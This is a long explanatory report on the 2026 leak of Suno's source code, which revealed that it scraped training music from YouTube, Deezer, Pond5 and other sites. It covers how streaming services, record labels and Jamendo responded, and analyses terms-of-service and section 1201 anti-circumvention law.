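# How YouTube, Deezer, record labels and artists responded to the July 2026 Suno leak

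## What did the leak show, and how did Suno answer?

Suno is an American company whose software turns a short written description into a complete song, with vocals and instruments, within seconds. In November 2025 a hacker broke into its systems and copied source code that appears to date from 2023 and 2024. The independent technology news site 404 Media made this public on July 15, 2026, in *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. The code lists places from which Suno had gathered music, including YouTube Music, the streaming service Deezer and the lyrics site Genius, with totals of how much it had taken. "The leak" here means that code, as 404 Media reported it. The article appeared during a legal fight that was already two years old, so it is often hard to tell reactions to the leak from moves planned before it.

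### Suno before the leak

Suno opened a test version of its music generator in July 2023. Three years later it was a large business. Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*, put it at more than 100 million users over its lifetime, 2 million paying subscribers, revenue at a rate of $300 million a year and 7 million generated tracks a day. Investors had just added to their stakes. Shulman (2026), in *The Next Chapter for Suno*, announced on June 3 that the company had raised over $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. (Mikey Shulman is Suno's co-founder and chief executive.)

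Software like this learns from existing music. In its first court answer to the record labels, Suno (2024) said it showed a neural network tens of millions of recordings, from which the network learned statistical patterns, such as the usual shape of a pop song or how drumming differs between country and hip-hop. Those recordings, with their lyrics and written descriptions, are the training data. According to Universal Music Group (UMG) and Sony's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Suno copies recordings and their descriptions from the web, removes what it does not want, converts the rest into a format the model can process, and trains the model on the result. The first step, collecting material from websites automatically and in bulk, is called scraping.

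Much of that music was under copyright. In June 2024 companies from the Universal, Sony and Warner groups sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts (the first suit). They accused it of copying their recordings without permission or payment, and warned that machine-made songs would flood the market and compete with the originals. Suno's main defence is fair use, a rule of US law that permits some copying of protected works without permission. It argues that the copies are used only in development, where no listener hears them, and that the songs it produces are new. The labels reply that the use is commercial and that the output substitutes for the recordings it was built on. They want statutory damages of up to $150,000 per recording, an amount set by law that requires no proof of actual loss. Warner settled in November 2025 and became a licensing partner. Universal and Sony continued their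 case, and a second suit followed in the same court on September 18, 2026.

In September 2025 the labels had also raised the question of how Suno obtained the recordings. YouTube offers most of its music for streaming only, and its terms of service restrict what people may do with the recordings. Saving a stream as a permanent file when the service does not offer that option is called stream ripping. According to UMG and Sony, YouTube also uses a "rolling cipher" to stop unauthorised downloads, which encrypts the address of the underlying media file by a method that changes from time to time. Some tools can fetch the file anyway, including yt-dlp, an open-source program for downloading online video and audio. Suno has since admitted in court that it used yt-dlp on YouTube.

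Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing certain technical protections. An anti-circumvention claim under this section is separate from any claim about copying and carries its own statutory damages of up to $2,500 per act. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* explains that Suno's fair-use defence addresses the copying but not the bypassing.

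Smaller claimants had also gone to court. Jamendo, a music-licensing platform in Luxembourg that is also named in the stolen code, sued on June 29, 2026, about two weeks before the leak became public. It alleges that Suno trained on a set of roughly 55,600 tracks whose licence allowed only non-commercial academic use. An independent musician named Justice was already suing in August 2025, according to Complete Music Update (2025), over both the copying of his music and what Suno's software produced from it. Lazarus noted that Germany's music rights organisation was waiting for a ruling due on July 31.

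### How the code came out

The hacker, who uses the name ellie.191, claimed to have broken in with one Suno employee's login, according to Music Business Worldwide. The hacker said they obtained the login through Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading malicious program that collects credentials for code-hosting and cloud services. Have I Been Pwned (2026), which tells people whether their details have appeared in a breach, dates the intrusion to November 25, 2025, and counts about 55.3 million email addresses in the stolen customer data. The hacker claimed no particular motive and told 404 Media, "I like to hack anything and everything."

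The strongest support for the leaked material comes from Suno itself, which matters because an anonymous hacker's word is weak evidence. A Suno spokesperson confirmed that an incident took place in November 2025 and said it "primarily involved outdated source code". The statement, as quoted in the press, did not call the code fake or dispute any figures.

### The figures

A comment in one file lists the sources the program would draw on and includes the note "non-music will be filtered out". Another file gives the size of each dataset in hours, and 404 Media published nine of these totals. The shares in the last column are calculated from the hours.

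| Name in the code | Apparent source | Hours of audio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music | 152,162 | 39.9% |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music (2,013,545 clips) | 113,879 | 29.8% |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock library that Shutterstock owns | 62,117 | 16.3% |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 | 5.1% |
| genius_hq | Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 | 4.6% |
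| deezer | Deezer, a subscription streaming service | 12,287 | 3.2% |
| jamendo | Jamendo, a licensing platform | 3,726 | 1.0% |
| freesound | Freesound, a sound library | 410 | 0.1% |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet-music site | 103 | under 0.1% |
| **Total** | | **381,813** | |

The audio runs to about 43.6 years in total. The two sets with YouTube names make up about 70% of it, and Deezer accounts for about 3%.

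According to the article's opening line, Suno scraped "millions of songs and lyrics" from YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius. The figures support "millions" for YouTube Music but not for Deezer alone. The youtube_music data has 2,013,545 clips and 113,879 hours of audio, an average of 3.4 minutes a clip, which is a normal length for a song. At that length, Deezer's 12,287 hours would be roughly 217,000 tracks. The number would be higher if Suno had saved only the short samples that streaming services often play to people without a subscription, but even at 30 seconds each, there would be fewer than 1.5 million. The 3.4-minute average may also be somewhat off, since the clip count and the hours come from different files, which Suno may have updated at different times.

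The same arithmetic gives about 1.1 million tracks for Pond5, which advertises 2.5 million. That fits 404 Media's judgement that Suno took a substantial part of the library. Stock music often runs shorter than a pop song, so the true share could well be larger. The Jamendo figure is small, at 3,726 hours. Dividing it by the 55,600 tracks in the complaint from the Jamendo lawsuit gives almost exactly four minutes a track. This is consistent with the two numbers describing the same collection, but doesn't prove that they do.

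All these sums treat the nine sets as separate, but some may overlap, most obviously the two from YouTube. "Tagged" might mean that Suno added descriptions to music it already had. If ytm_tagged includes everything in youtube_music, the total drops to about 268,000 hours, or 30.6 years, and YouTube's share to 57%. Genius hosts no recordings itself, as MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* points out, although Apple Music subscribers can play songs through its pages. The 17,615 hours of "genius_hq" audio must therefore have reached Suno indirectly. Suno may have matched lyrics from Genius with recordings from somewhere else, in which case those hours might duplicate part of the YouTube material.

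Another piece of leaked code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to get voices without accompaniment. A second indicated that Suno scraped YouTube through proxies from Bright Data, a company that sells scraping tools and data services. Proxies are relay computers that can make requests seem to come from many different visitors, so a website has more trouble noticing and blocking bulk downloads. A third used an online directory called PodcastIndex to pick out some 420,000 podcasts with at least five half-hour episodes each. Suno tried to download about a million hours of these podcasts, which works out to about five half-hour episodes from each, so that may have been the plan. The total would have been more than two and a half times all the audio in the table, but how much Suno actually downloaded is unknown.

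### What the code leaves open

The leak shows where Suno collected audio and, for nine datasets, roughly how much, but it shows much less about how Suno used that audio. In its court answer of September 1, Suno (2026) dates the test version to July 2023, version 3 to March 2024, version 3.5 to May 2024 and version 4 to November 2024. Code from 2023 and 2024 could belong to any of these versions, and nothing that 404 Media published ties a given dataset to a given release. Suno could also have removed some recordings during cleaning, before training. It would be surprising if Suno had gathered 62,000 hours from Pond5 and used none of it, but showing that version 4 was trained on Pond5 audio would require more evidence.

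404 Media also found that the leaked files did not show exactly how Suno scraped the sites other than YouTube. For YouTube, the evidence includes the proxies in the leak and Suno's own admissions elsewhere. The gap matters most for Deezer and Pond5, because both charge for access.

The nine datasets are probably not all of the training data. At 3.4 minutes each, 381,813 hours would be a little under 7 million recordings, even if the datasets did not overlap. Suno has told the court that it used tens of millions. Either the files record an early stage of the collecting, or there were other datasets that the hacker did not get or 404 Media did not publish. In May 2026 Suno asked the court to keep the exact number of recordings secret, arguing that rivals would profit from knowing it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno moves to keep size of its AI training data sealed*.

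The evidence about YouTube was the least new part of the leak. Suno had told the labels as early as May 2025, during the first suit, that it had downloaded audio from YouTube, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* later reported from a judge's order. The leaked code confirmed the labels' charge that Suno had ripped songs from the site, as 404 Media reported. But the leak mostly gave outsiders the names of the other sources and a sense of their relative size.

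### Suno's reply

A Suno spokesperson responded in a statement to 404 Media that other outlets then quoted. In its one sentence on the training data, which Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reproduces, Suno said it had trained its models on "publicly available music files and related metadata" accessible on other companies' websites "on the open Internet". It added that it had already said so in public filings. The sentence on training data doesn't name any websites, so it neither confirms nor denies that Suno used files from Deezer, Pond5, Genius or YouTube.

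The spokesperson was more specific about the breach, saying that Suno had detected a "limited security incident" in November 2025, contained it quickly and investigated at once. According to the spokesperson, the code was outdated and "no longer in use", the hacker had obtained no sensitive personal information, and Suno had no access to customers' full card numbers in Stripe, the payment service it uses. The company said it had decided that privacy law did not require it to notify customers individually. It also said it had filed the training-data disclosure that California law requires.

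As far as anyone can tell, the code is "outdated", as Suno said, but that doesn't settle whether Suno kept the music or still used models trained on it. A company can retire a download script and keep both the files it fetched and the models it trained on them. Suno did not claim to have deleted anything, and its statement described training on public files without limiting the practice to earlier models. Suno later announced, in August 2026, that it would retire all its earlier models once a new generation arrived. It launched that generation as v6 in September, and says it trained v6 on licensed music, its users' creations and its own work.

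The rest of Suno's statement, reproduced in the blog post *Suno Hack and Audio Scraping*, was about imitation. Suno said that it builds its models around a principle it calls "Original Creation, By Design", and that it intentionally leaves out artist names as a category of training metadata, the descriptive information attached to each recording. The purpose is for the models to make new songs rather than copies of an artist's existing work. Suno also said that its filters block users from prompting with the names of particular artists, songs or albums, and from uploading lyrics or recordings that match existing works.

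This part of Suno's reply covers metadata and output. It doesn't address the complaint from the scraped services and the record labels, which was that Suno took the recordings. If a famous singer's recording is in the training data with the singer's name removed, the model will still learn from the voice. The excerpts that 404 Media published don't show what metadata Suno kept, so they can't be used to test its claim about names. Older evidence casts doubt on its claim about filters. UMG and Sony describe tests, carried out before they sued in June 2024, in which Suno accepted prompts that named artists. The prompts "1954 rock and roll bill haley comets" and "1950s rock and roll, jerry lee lewis, sun studio", entered with the original lyrics, returned songs that strongly resembled "Rock Around the Clock" and "Great Balls of Fire". Suno countered that the labels had misused the tool and broken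 its rules, and that its safeguards work in ordinary use. The safeguards may have improved in the two years since.

### "Abiding by paywalls"

The filings the spokesperson meant go back to August 1, 2024, when Suno first answered the labels in court. Until then it had kept quiet about its sources. Suno said it was "no secret" that the tens of millions of recordings it trained on presumably included some that the labels own, and that the case was "not a 'whodunnit'". It wrote that the training data covered nearly every music file of "reasonable quality" that was "accessible on the open Internet", though it named no source then either. 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on ‘Essentially All Music’* reported at the time that the labels' trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, called the admission "a major concession of facts".

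Suno had said that it collected the files while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". The July 2026 statement, as the press quoted it, contains no such assurance. The assurance still appears in Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, a notice under the California law, but that notice covers only the company's speech models. Suno adds there that it does not create logins to get training data from sites that require one.

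Whether the leak contradicts Suno's 2024 statement depends on the site. Most music on YouTube is free and requires no password, so Suno could have ripped all of it without bypassing a paywall or password. The dispute there is over the phrase "and the like." If it covers YouTube's rolling cipher, and the cipher is the kind of barrier the labels say it is, the statement was wrong when Suno made it.

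Deezer and Pond5 are harder to reconcile with Suno's 2024 wording, "accessible on the open Internet". Music Business Worldwide noted that both services require payment, but drew no conclusion. Suno might have acted innocently, by taking only free samples or by finding the same tracks on an open site and using "deezer" to label the source of the descriptions. It might also have downloaded the tracks through a paid account, which would respect the paywall in a narrow sense but fit poorly with the 2024 wording. Or it might have bypassed the paywall. The published excerpts do not show which of these happened, and Suno has not said how it obtained the 12,287 hours it filed under Deezer's name.

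## How did YouTube, Deezer and the other scraped services respond?

Deezer has not publicly explained why its name was on those hours either. No statement about the leak has turned up from Deezer or YouTube. Music Business Worldwide named both services in its report but quoted only Suno. Deezer, a French company, is unlikely to have missed the news, since Baba Aissa (2026) covered it within a day for the French technology site Numerama, in *Un hacker pirate Suno et dévoile comment l'IA musicale a pillé YouTube*.

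The silence is hard to interpret. Either company might have complained to Suno privately, followed legal advice to say nothing, or seen no reason to comment on code that was two or three years old.

YouTube and Deezer both changed how they treat AI music in the months after the leak, but those changes apply to finished AI songs that people upload. The leak concerned recordings taken from the services for Suno's training data, so removing AI songs from a platform would not address the scraping.

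### YouTube

YouTube had publicly stated its view of this kind of downloading two years before the leak. In April 2024, Bloomberg asked Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, about the possibility that OpenAI had trained its video generator, Sora, on YouTube videos. Mohan did not claim to know whether it had, but said that training on them would be a "clear violation" of YouTube's terms of service, which do not let outsiders download videos or transcripts. He argued that creators who upload their work expect other people to keep to those terms.

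By that standard Suno broke the rules too, since it admits to using yt-dlp on YouTube. But Mohan was answering a hypothetical question about a different company, and nobody at YouTube appears to have applied the standard to Suno after the leak. According to Music Business Worldwide, 404 Media had already reported that the chipmaker Nvidia and Runway ML, which makes video-generation software, also scraped YouTube for training data. The Nvidia report led to a class action against the company in 2025.

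YouTube's position is complicated because its owner, Google, makes its own music generator, Lyria 3. Google launched it in February 2026 in the Gemini app, where it turns text and image prompts into songs of up to 30 seconds. On March 6, a group of independent artists, songwriters and producers sued Google, accusing it of training Lyria 3 on unlicensed music from YouTube. This was the first such case against Google, after two years of lawsuits by music rights holders against Suno and its rival Udio, according to Practice Source's *Google Pulled Into AI Music Litigation Fray*, which summarises a Billboard report. Google argues that YouTube's terms let it use uploads for its own AI.

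In principle, Google's argument is compatible with what Mohan said. The terms are a contract, which can give YouTube more rights over an upload than it gives a visitor. If Google is right about the licence, it had permission that Suno lacked.

Mohan had appealed to what creators expect when they upload their work, but the people suing over Lyria 3 are creators who say Google had no licence to train on theirs. They could easily have quoted anything YouTube said about Suno harming musicians. YouTube could have said only that Suno broke the contract, but that would have drawn attention to how much the same contract is supposed to give Google. It is not known whether these risks are why YouTube made no public statement.

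### The payout rule

On December 4, 2026, YouTube announced that tracks it considers "fully AI" would stop earning a share of YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscription revenue. The tracks will stay on YouTube, as Boles (2026) points out in *Suno Backs YouTube AI Payout Cut, Plans Human Badge*. YouTube's Waleed Diab told Billboard that they can also still earn advertising money on the free service. YouTube also added a tool that lets artists scan for AI imitations of their singing voice and ask for the imitations to be removed.

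YouTube pools subscription money and divides it according to each track's share of streams, so every play of an AI song slightly reduces what everyone else earns. If fully AI tracks drew 3% of plays, the top of the range Deezer reports for its own service, excluding them would spread the same pool over the remaining 97%. Every other track would then earn about 3.1% more per play, a very small raise for most musicians. People who upload AI songs in bulk for the subscription money would be affected more, since they would get none of it.

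There is little reason to think the leak prompted the rule. The rule came almost five months later, and Boles does not connect the two. Other services were moving in the same direction. Tidal, a streaming service that does not appear among the published datasets, had stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated music in June, before the leak. On November 24 it said it would also reject and remove such tracks, starting December 9.

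Suno's reaction was fairly friendly, even though its users stood to lose money. On December 7, CEO Mikey Shulman wrote in a blog post that payment should be built around "rewarding human artistry and creativity". Boles took the post as an endorsement and called Suno the first company to back the rule publicly. Schwarzkopp (2026) was more cautious in *Suno-CEO pflichtet YouTube bei und setzt voll auf Selbstauskunft*, published in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, noting that Shulman agreed with the spirit of YouTube's decision but left open whether Suno would support the exclusion itself, which would hardly help its business.

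Schwarzkopp's reading seems closer to what Shulman wrote. The post argues that payment should depend on human effort and intention, not only on the tools used. It also makes the familiar comparison with drum machines and sampling, which once raised questions and are now ordinary. On this view, an artist who writes, arranges and records a song with conventional software and then remasters it in Suno should get credit for the whole process.

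The rule's effect depends largely on what "fully AI" means, and YouTube has not said how it will decide. In the post, Shulman argues that people should have to disclose when they made an entire song from one quick prompt. Suno says that users make more than 80% of its songs in Custom Mode, where they shape the lyrics, style and structure, and the rest in Simple Mode, which has a single prompt box. If "fully AI" meant "made from one prompt", fewer than a fifth of Suno's songs would be likely to count. A test that detects traces of a generator in the sound, as Deezer's does, would probably also catch many Custom Mode songs, because Suno still generates the audio. Suno therefore loses little by agreeing with the rule, provided that YouTube adopts a definition similar to Suno's.

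Suno also promised two tools that could influence that definition. "Liner Notes" will be private, read-only links that show how much human work went into a song, and users can choose to share them with platforms or distributors. An optional badge will mark songs with a minimum amount of verifiable human creativity, but Suno has not published the threshold or how it will be checked. Boles sees a conflict of interest in Suno issuing badges for tracks made with its own software, and expects platforms to want independent checks before they let a badge affect a payment. Schwarzkopp adds that both tools are voluntary, and that Suno named no mechanism for the one disclosure it says should be required.

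Neither writer reports any comment from Shulman on the audio Suno took from YouTube. Boles says Suno's admission about that audio makes its support for a YouTube rule more awkward than it first looks.

### Deezer before the leak

Deezer had taken a firmer public position on training than YouTube had. In late 2024 it signed the Statement on AI Training, which describes the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI as "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and says that it "must not be permitted". More than 30,000 people, most of them creators, had signed by then, along with some companies. Deezer was the first music streaming platform to sign, and when it later announced that it would sell its detection technology, it said it was still the only streaming platform to have done so.

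Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, returned to the subject in June 2025, when the company began labelling AI music for listeners. The Star's *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* (2025) quotes his warning that "copyright law is being put into question in favor of training AI models". That November, Deezer (2025) published an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. Of those surveyed, 65% said that AI companies should not be allowed to train on copyrighted material, and 73% thought it unethical to use such material without approval.

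This leaves little doubt that Deezer opposes unlicensed training in general. But Deezer has not publicly said that Suno trained on music from its service without a license, or that it plans to do anything about it.

Most of what Deezer has built deals with AI music after it reaches the service. Its detection tool, in use since January 2025, searches each track for small artefacts that AI generators leave in the audio. People usually cannot hear these artefacts, which rarely occur in real recordings. They differ between generators, so the tool can often identify which one made a song, such as Suno or Udio. Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. It has offered the technology to other companies since January 2026, and Billboard uses it to find AI-generated tracks in its charts. On June 11, a month before the leak, Deezer (2026) also launched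 a free online version that lets people check their playlists from 20 of the most common platforms for AI music.

Deezer says the tool misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human-made ones. At the June 2026 level of 90,000 new AI tracks a day, it would miss about 180 daily. The same number of human-made tracks would produce fewer than nine false alarms. These are Deezer's own error rates, and it has a product to sell, but if they are even roughly right, the tool is accurate enough to base a policy on.

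### Deezer after the leak

On July 21, six days after 404 Media's article, Deezer announced that AI-generated tracks had for the first time exceeded half of all new uploads. The share peaked in June, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Lanternier said that "we are taking additional steps to safeguard the rights of artists and songwriters". Under two new rules, Deezer would take down AI tracks that people use for streaming fraud and AI tracks that nobody had streamed for at least six months. The second rule may well remove more tracks than the first, since listeners have few ways to find a song that Deezer never recommends.

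Streaming fraud usually means generating fake plays to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. AI music accounts for only 1% to 3% of all streams on the service. If 85% of those are fake, genuine plays of AI music make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Deezer acknowledges that its policy of not recommending AI tracks keeps this share down, so the low share doesn't quite show that people dislike AI music.

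Deezer does not mention the leak in the announcement, although the date makes it look like a reply. It names Suno only as one of the generators that its tool can recognise, and attributes the new rules to the level that uploads reached in June, before the leak became public.

The announcement also followed similar ones. In June 2025 Deezer had said that AI tracks made up 18% of daily uploads, or about 20,000 a day, and its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gave the 44% figure for April 2026. The 2025 figures imply that Deezer was then receiving roughly 91,000 human-made tracks a day. If AI tracks were more than half of uploads on the peak days of June 2026, Deezer must have been receiving fewer than about 90,000 human-made tracks on those days. Nearly all the growth in uploads therefore seems to have come from AI. With the AI share rising that fast,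 Deezer would probably have made a similar announcement that summer even if nobody had hacked Suno.

Lanternier also appeared on the French radio station RTL on the morning of July 21. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) presents the interview as a discussion of the mass arrival of AI-made music and Deezer's efforts to counter it. In the headline, Deezer insists that the battle "is not lost". The written summary does not mention Suno or scraping, though the subject could have come up during the interview, which lasts almost eight minutes.

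In October Deezer announced a switch that will let users hide AI-generated music when they search. It promised the feature before the end of the year, for listeners who want to avoid such music completely (Wendel 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Deezer already left AI tracks out of its recommendations, but people could still find them by searching. By then it had detected more than 42 million AI tracks since introducing its detection tool. It had counted 13.4 million in 2025, which leaves more than 28 million for the first nine and a half months of 2026, or about 100,000 a day. That is above the June level, so either uploads kept rising over the summer or the two totals count slightly different things.

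The last of these announcements, on November 17, presented the second edition of the Ipsos survey, which again covered 9,000 people in the same eight countries. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods. Among streaming users, 41% said they would like to filter such music out, which lends some support to the October switch.

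Deezer put the most emphasis on the difference between how many listeners think they have AI music and how many do. In the Ipsos survey, 74% of streaming users did not think their playlists contained any fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who switched to it from other services in October and found at least one such track in nearly 57% of them, up from 43% in June. The comparison is somewhat loose, because the survey covered a different group of people and a single AI song in a large library is enough to count. Still, Deezer's new customers would have to be very unusual to explain a difference that large.

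Listeners could also easily be mistaken. In the 2025 survey, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant labelling all three songs correctly, someone tossing a coin for each would pass one time in eight, so a 3% pass rate is well below chance. That would mean something about the songs misled people, perhaps that the AI ones sounded like what they expected from a human.

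Attitudes in the United States had become much more negative in a year. The share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for making music fell by 17 points to 37%, and the share who expect it to play a significant part in music creation fell by 11 points to 51%. The leak happened between the two surveys, but so did lawsuits and the release of new AI models and a great many AI songs, so the leak's effect can't be separated from theirs. Deezer also runs the survey every year, so repeating it was not necessarily a response to the leak.

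Deezer does not appear to have linked any of these measures to the leak. Its stated reasons are fraud, royalties and what listeners want.

### Jamendo

Jamendo sued Suno on June 29, before the leak became public, so the suit can't have been a response to it. Jamendo is asking for at least €17.8 million (about $20 million), or about €320 for each of the roughly 55,600 tracks in the complaint. The labels' maximum of $150,000 per recording is about four hundred times Jamendo's minimum per track.

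Jamendo's complaint also differs from the labels' charge of stream ripping. The tracks were licensed for academic use only, and Jamendo says that Suno never paid for a commercial licence. Researchers could presumably obtain the tracks legitimately. If so, Suno may not have needed to scrape Jamendo's website or get around any barrier, and the dispute is about what the licence allowed it to do with the files. Jamendo may have been able to sue before the leak because it could base its case on a specific set of tracks and their licence, without seeing Suno's code.

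The leak may still be useful to Jamendo because it shows that Suno kept a dataset under Jamendo's name. Music Business Worldwide described the lawsuit in its article on the leak but quoted no reaction from Jamendo.

### Pond5, Genius and the others

No reply has turned up from Pond5, Genius or Bright Data either, but the press follows these companies less closely than YouTube or Deezer, so a reply is more likely to have gone unreported. Pond5, for example, could have written to the musicians whose tracks it sells without any news site reporting it.

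Of the three, Pond5 seems to have the most obvious grievance. It charges for its music and was the largest source in the published figures after YouTube. A company that wanted that much stock music for training would normally have to negotiate a price with Pond5 or its owner, Shutterstock. If Suno did pay, either side could confirm it in a brief statement.

Genius's position is less clear, since the audio filed under its name must have come from somewhere else. Suno most likely took lyrics from Genius, and the rights to those generally belong to songwriters and their publishers.

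Bright Data is in the leak as a supplier of proxies, which leaves open whether it knew what its customer was downloading.

The remaining sites have received almost no attention. Music Business Worldwide's report contains no comment from Freesound or the International Music Score Library Project, a library of sheet music and recordings. Headlines named Deezer rather than the library, although the library accounts for over one and a half times as much audio in the leaked figures.

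## Did the scraping break the services' terms, and does that matter in court?

Suno almost certainly broke YouTube's terms of service by downloading music from the site in bulk. That alone does little to help the record labels, because the terms are a contract between YouTube and its users. The labels have instead accused Suno of bypassing a technical protection, which may violate section 1201 of US copyright law even if the copying itself was fair use. They could also argue that fair use is a weaker defence for someone who obtained the copies unlawfully. Courts haven't settled either point, and the argument so far has been about YouTube, not Deezer.

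### What the terms forbid

YouTube's terms let people watch and listen through its player but forbid downloading unless YouTube offers a way to do it or gives permission. They also ban automated access, except by public search engines and by anyone with YouTube's written permission. Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add 'Stream Ripping' Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025) describes stream ripping as a type of music piracy that these terms prohibit.

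The scraping described in the leak falls under both bans. Suno gathered more than two million clips under the name "youtube_music", far too many to save by hand, and apparently sent its requests through Bright Data's proxies. YouTube probably did not give permission, since that would be an excellent defence and Suno has never mentioned it.

Deezer's terms restrict its music to private listening. Subscribers can save songs for offline play, but only inside Deezer's own app. If Suno took full tracks from Deezer for its training data, that would be hard to call private listening, even if Suno paid for a subscription.

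The attempt to fetch a million hours of podcasts may not have broken any website's rules, because podcasters normally publish their episodes for anyone to download. The podcasters could still object to the use of their episodes for training.

### Who could sue over the terms?

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The labels have their own agreements with YouTube, but they are not parties to the terms YouTube sets for visitors. YouTube could sue Suno for breaking those terms, and Deezer could sue over its own, but neither is known to have done so.

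YouTube would first have to show that Suno had accepted its terms, which could be difficult if Suno never logged in. Meta lost a similar case against Bright Data, the company whose proxies appear in the leak, over the scraping of Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 a federal judge in California, Edward Chen, ruled that Meta's terms did not cover public pages that Bright Data had scraped while logged out. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so YouTube might do better.

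Another case that Bright Data won would then present YouTube with a second obstacle. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued Bright Data for copying public posts and selling them in breach of X's terms. In May 2024 William Alsup, a judge in the same court as Chen, dismissed the suit, holding that federal copyright law overrode the claims about copying and selling. X's users own their posts, and X has only a licence to use them, so it has no right to stop others from copying them. If X could ban copying through its terms, it would in effect have a private copyright in other people's work and could forbid copying that the law allows as fair use.

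YouTube is in much the same position, since the labels and other uploaders own the recordings and YouTube has a licence. A claim that Suno broke the contract by downloading recordings would look much like a copyright claim from a company that doesn't own the copyright. Deezer would have the same difficulty. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, cites other rulings of this kind, including a 2024 ruling in which a judge dismissed state-law claims over the training of an image generator because copyright law already covered the subject.

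Alsup's ruling does not bind other courts, and it would not block every claim. YouTube could sue over the load on its servers, for example, which has nothing to do with who owns the music. But YouTube serves so much video that it would struggle to show harm from a few million downloads.

### Access and copying

The labels' section 1201 claim avoids these problems because it depends on what kind of protection YouTube uses, not on the terms. F. Dennis Saylor IV (2026), the judge in the labels' first suit against Suno, explains the difference in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*. An access control blocks a person from reaching the work, as a password does on a subscription site. A copy control lets the person see or hear the work but stops them from saving it. Section 1201 bans trafficking in tools for bypassing either kind. It also bans bypassing an access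 control, but not bypassing a copy control.

Congress left this gap partly because a person with legitimate access to a work may have a legitimate reason to copy it. If the copying is not legitimate, the owner can still sue for infringement, and the copier can argue fair use.

If YouTube's rolling cipher is only a copy control, Suno did not violate section 1201 by getting past it. Anyone can see the address of the page where a video plays, but the cipher hides the address of the media file itself. The labels say the cipher is meant to stop people from downloading, copying or distributing the video, or at least to make that harder.

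That description helps Suno somewhat, because a copy control is supposed to prevent downloading, copying and distributing. Suno's rival Udio, which has the same law firm and faces the same claim from Sony, argued that the labels' own allegations establish that the cipher is a copy control (Udio, 2025). The labels replied in that case that one measure can control both copying and access. Their best example is DVD encryption, which stops people from copying a disc and from watching it on an unlicensed player.

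The labels have a strong reason to want the cipher classed as an access control, because they could then win on section 1201 even if they lost on fair use. But according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), appeals courts disagree on whether a section 1201 claim needs some connection to copyright infringement. If it does, and Suno's copying was fair use, the labels might have no infringement to point to. Saylor did not list a connection to infringement among the things the labels must allege. He listed only that Suno circumvented a technological measure, that the measure effectively controls access, and that it protects a copyrighted work.

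### How the claim reached the case

The claim began when the labels asked Suno, as a routine part of the lawsuit, how it had acquired its training data. In May 2025, Suno replied that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools. On September 19, 2025, the labels asked Saylor for permission to add a section 1201 claim, a few weeks after Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a case about pirated books. The timing suggests that the labels had noticed how much the way a company obtained its training data could cost it.

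Suno opposed the request on October 3. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) reports that Suno argued the labels were confusing "accessing" songs with "copying" them. Anyone can play the songs on YouTube for free, so in Suno's view there was no access barrier to bypass. Its lawyers also called the claim "a gambit" to get around fair use.

Saylor took nearly eleven months to decide. On August 18, 2026, he allowed the labels to add the claim, and Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that they filed the new complaint a week later. The leak became public while he was deciding, but he does not mention it in his order. He relied on what the labels alleged and what Suno had told them, so he would probably have ruled the same way without the leak.

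At this stage Saylor had to assume the labels' allegations were true and decide only whether they made a plausible claim. No appeals court above him had interpreted this part of section 1201, so he drew three principles from cases elsewhere.

First, a measure can control access even if many people are allowed in. In *Disney v. VidAngel*, VidAngel had used third-party software to decrypt and copy films from discs. It argued that the encryption did not control access, because anyone could watch the discs on a licensed player. An appeals court disagreed in 2017, because a licensed player was the only authorised way to watch the films and VidAngel had not used one.

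Second, a measure doesn't control access to a work if people can bypass the measure and reach the work easily. In a case about Lexmark printers, an appeals court compared this to locking the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. Anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read its software straight from the printer's memory, so the code that checked for official toner cartridges didn't control access to the software.

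Third, using the authorised route without permission is not circumvention. In an older New York case, a company used someone else's password to enter a website. The court held that the company had not bypassed the password system, only used it without permission. So breaking YouTube's terms does not by itself violate section 1201, and the labels have to show that Suno got past the cipher.

Suno relied on the Lexmark case, since anyone seems to be able to play recordings on YouTube. But Saylor thought the case didn't apply to what the labels had alleged. As he understood the complaint, YouTube's video player is the only readily available way to play a recording on the site, and he found it reasonable to infer that the player must decode the hidden address. If so, every listener goes through the cipher without noticing it. He added that if Suno were right, the encryption on a DVD would stop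 being an access control once the studios gave away a player with every disc.

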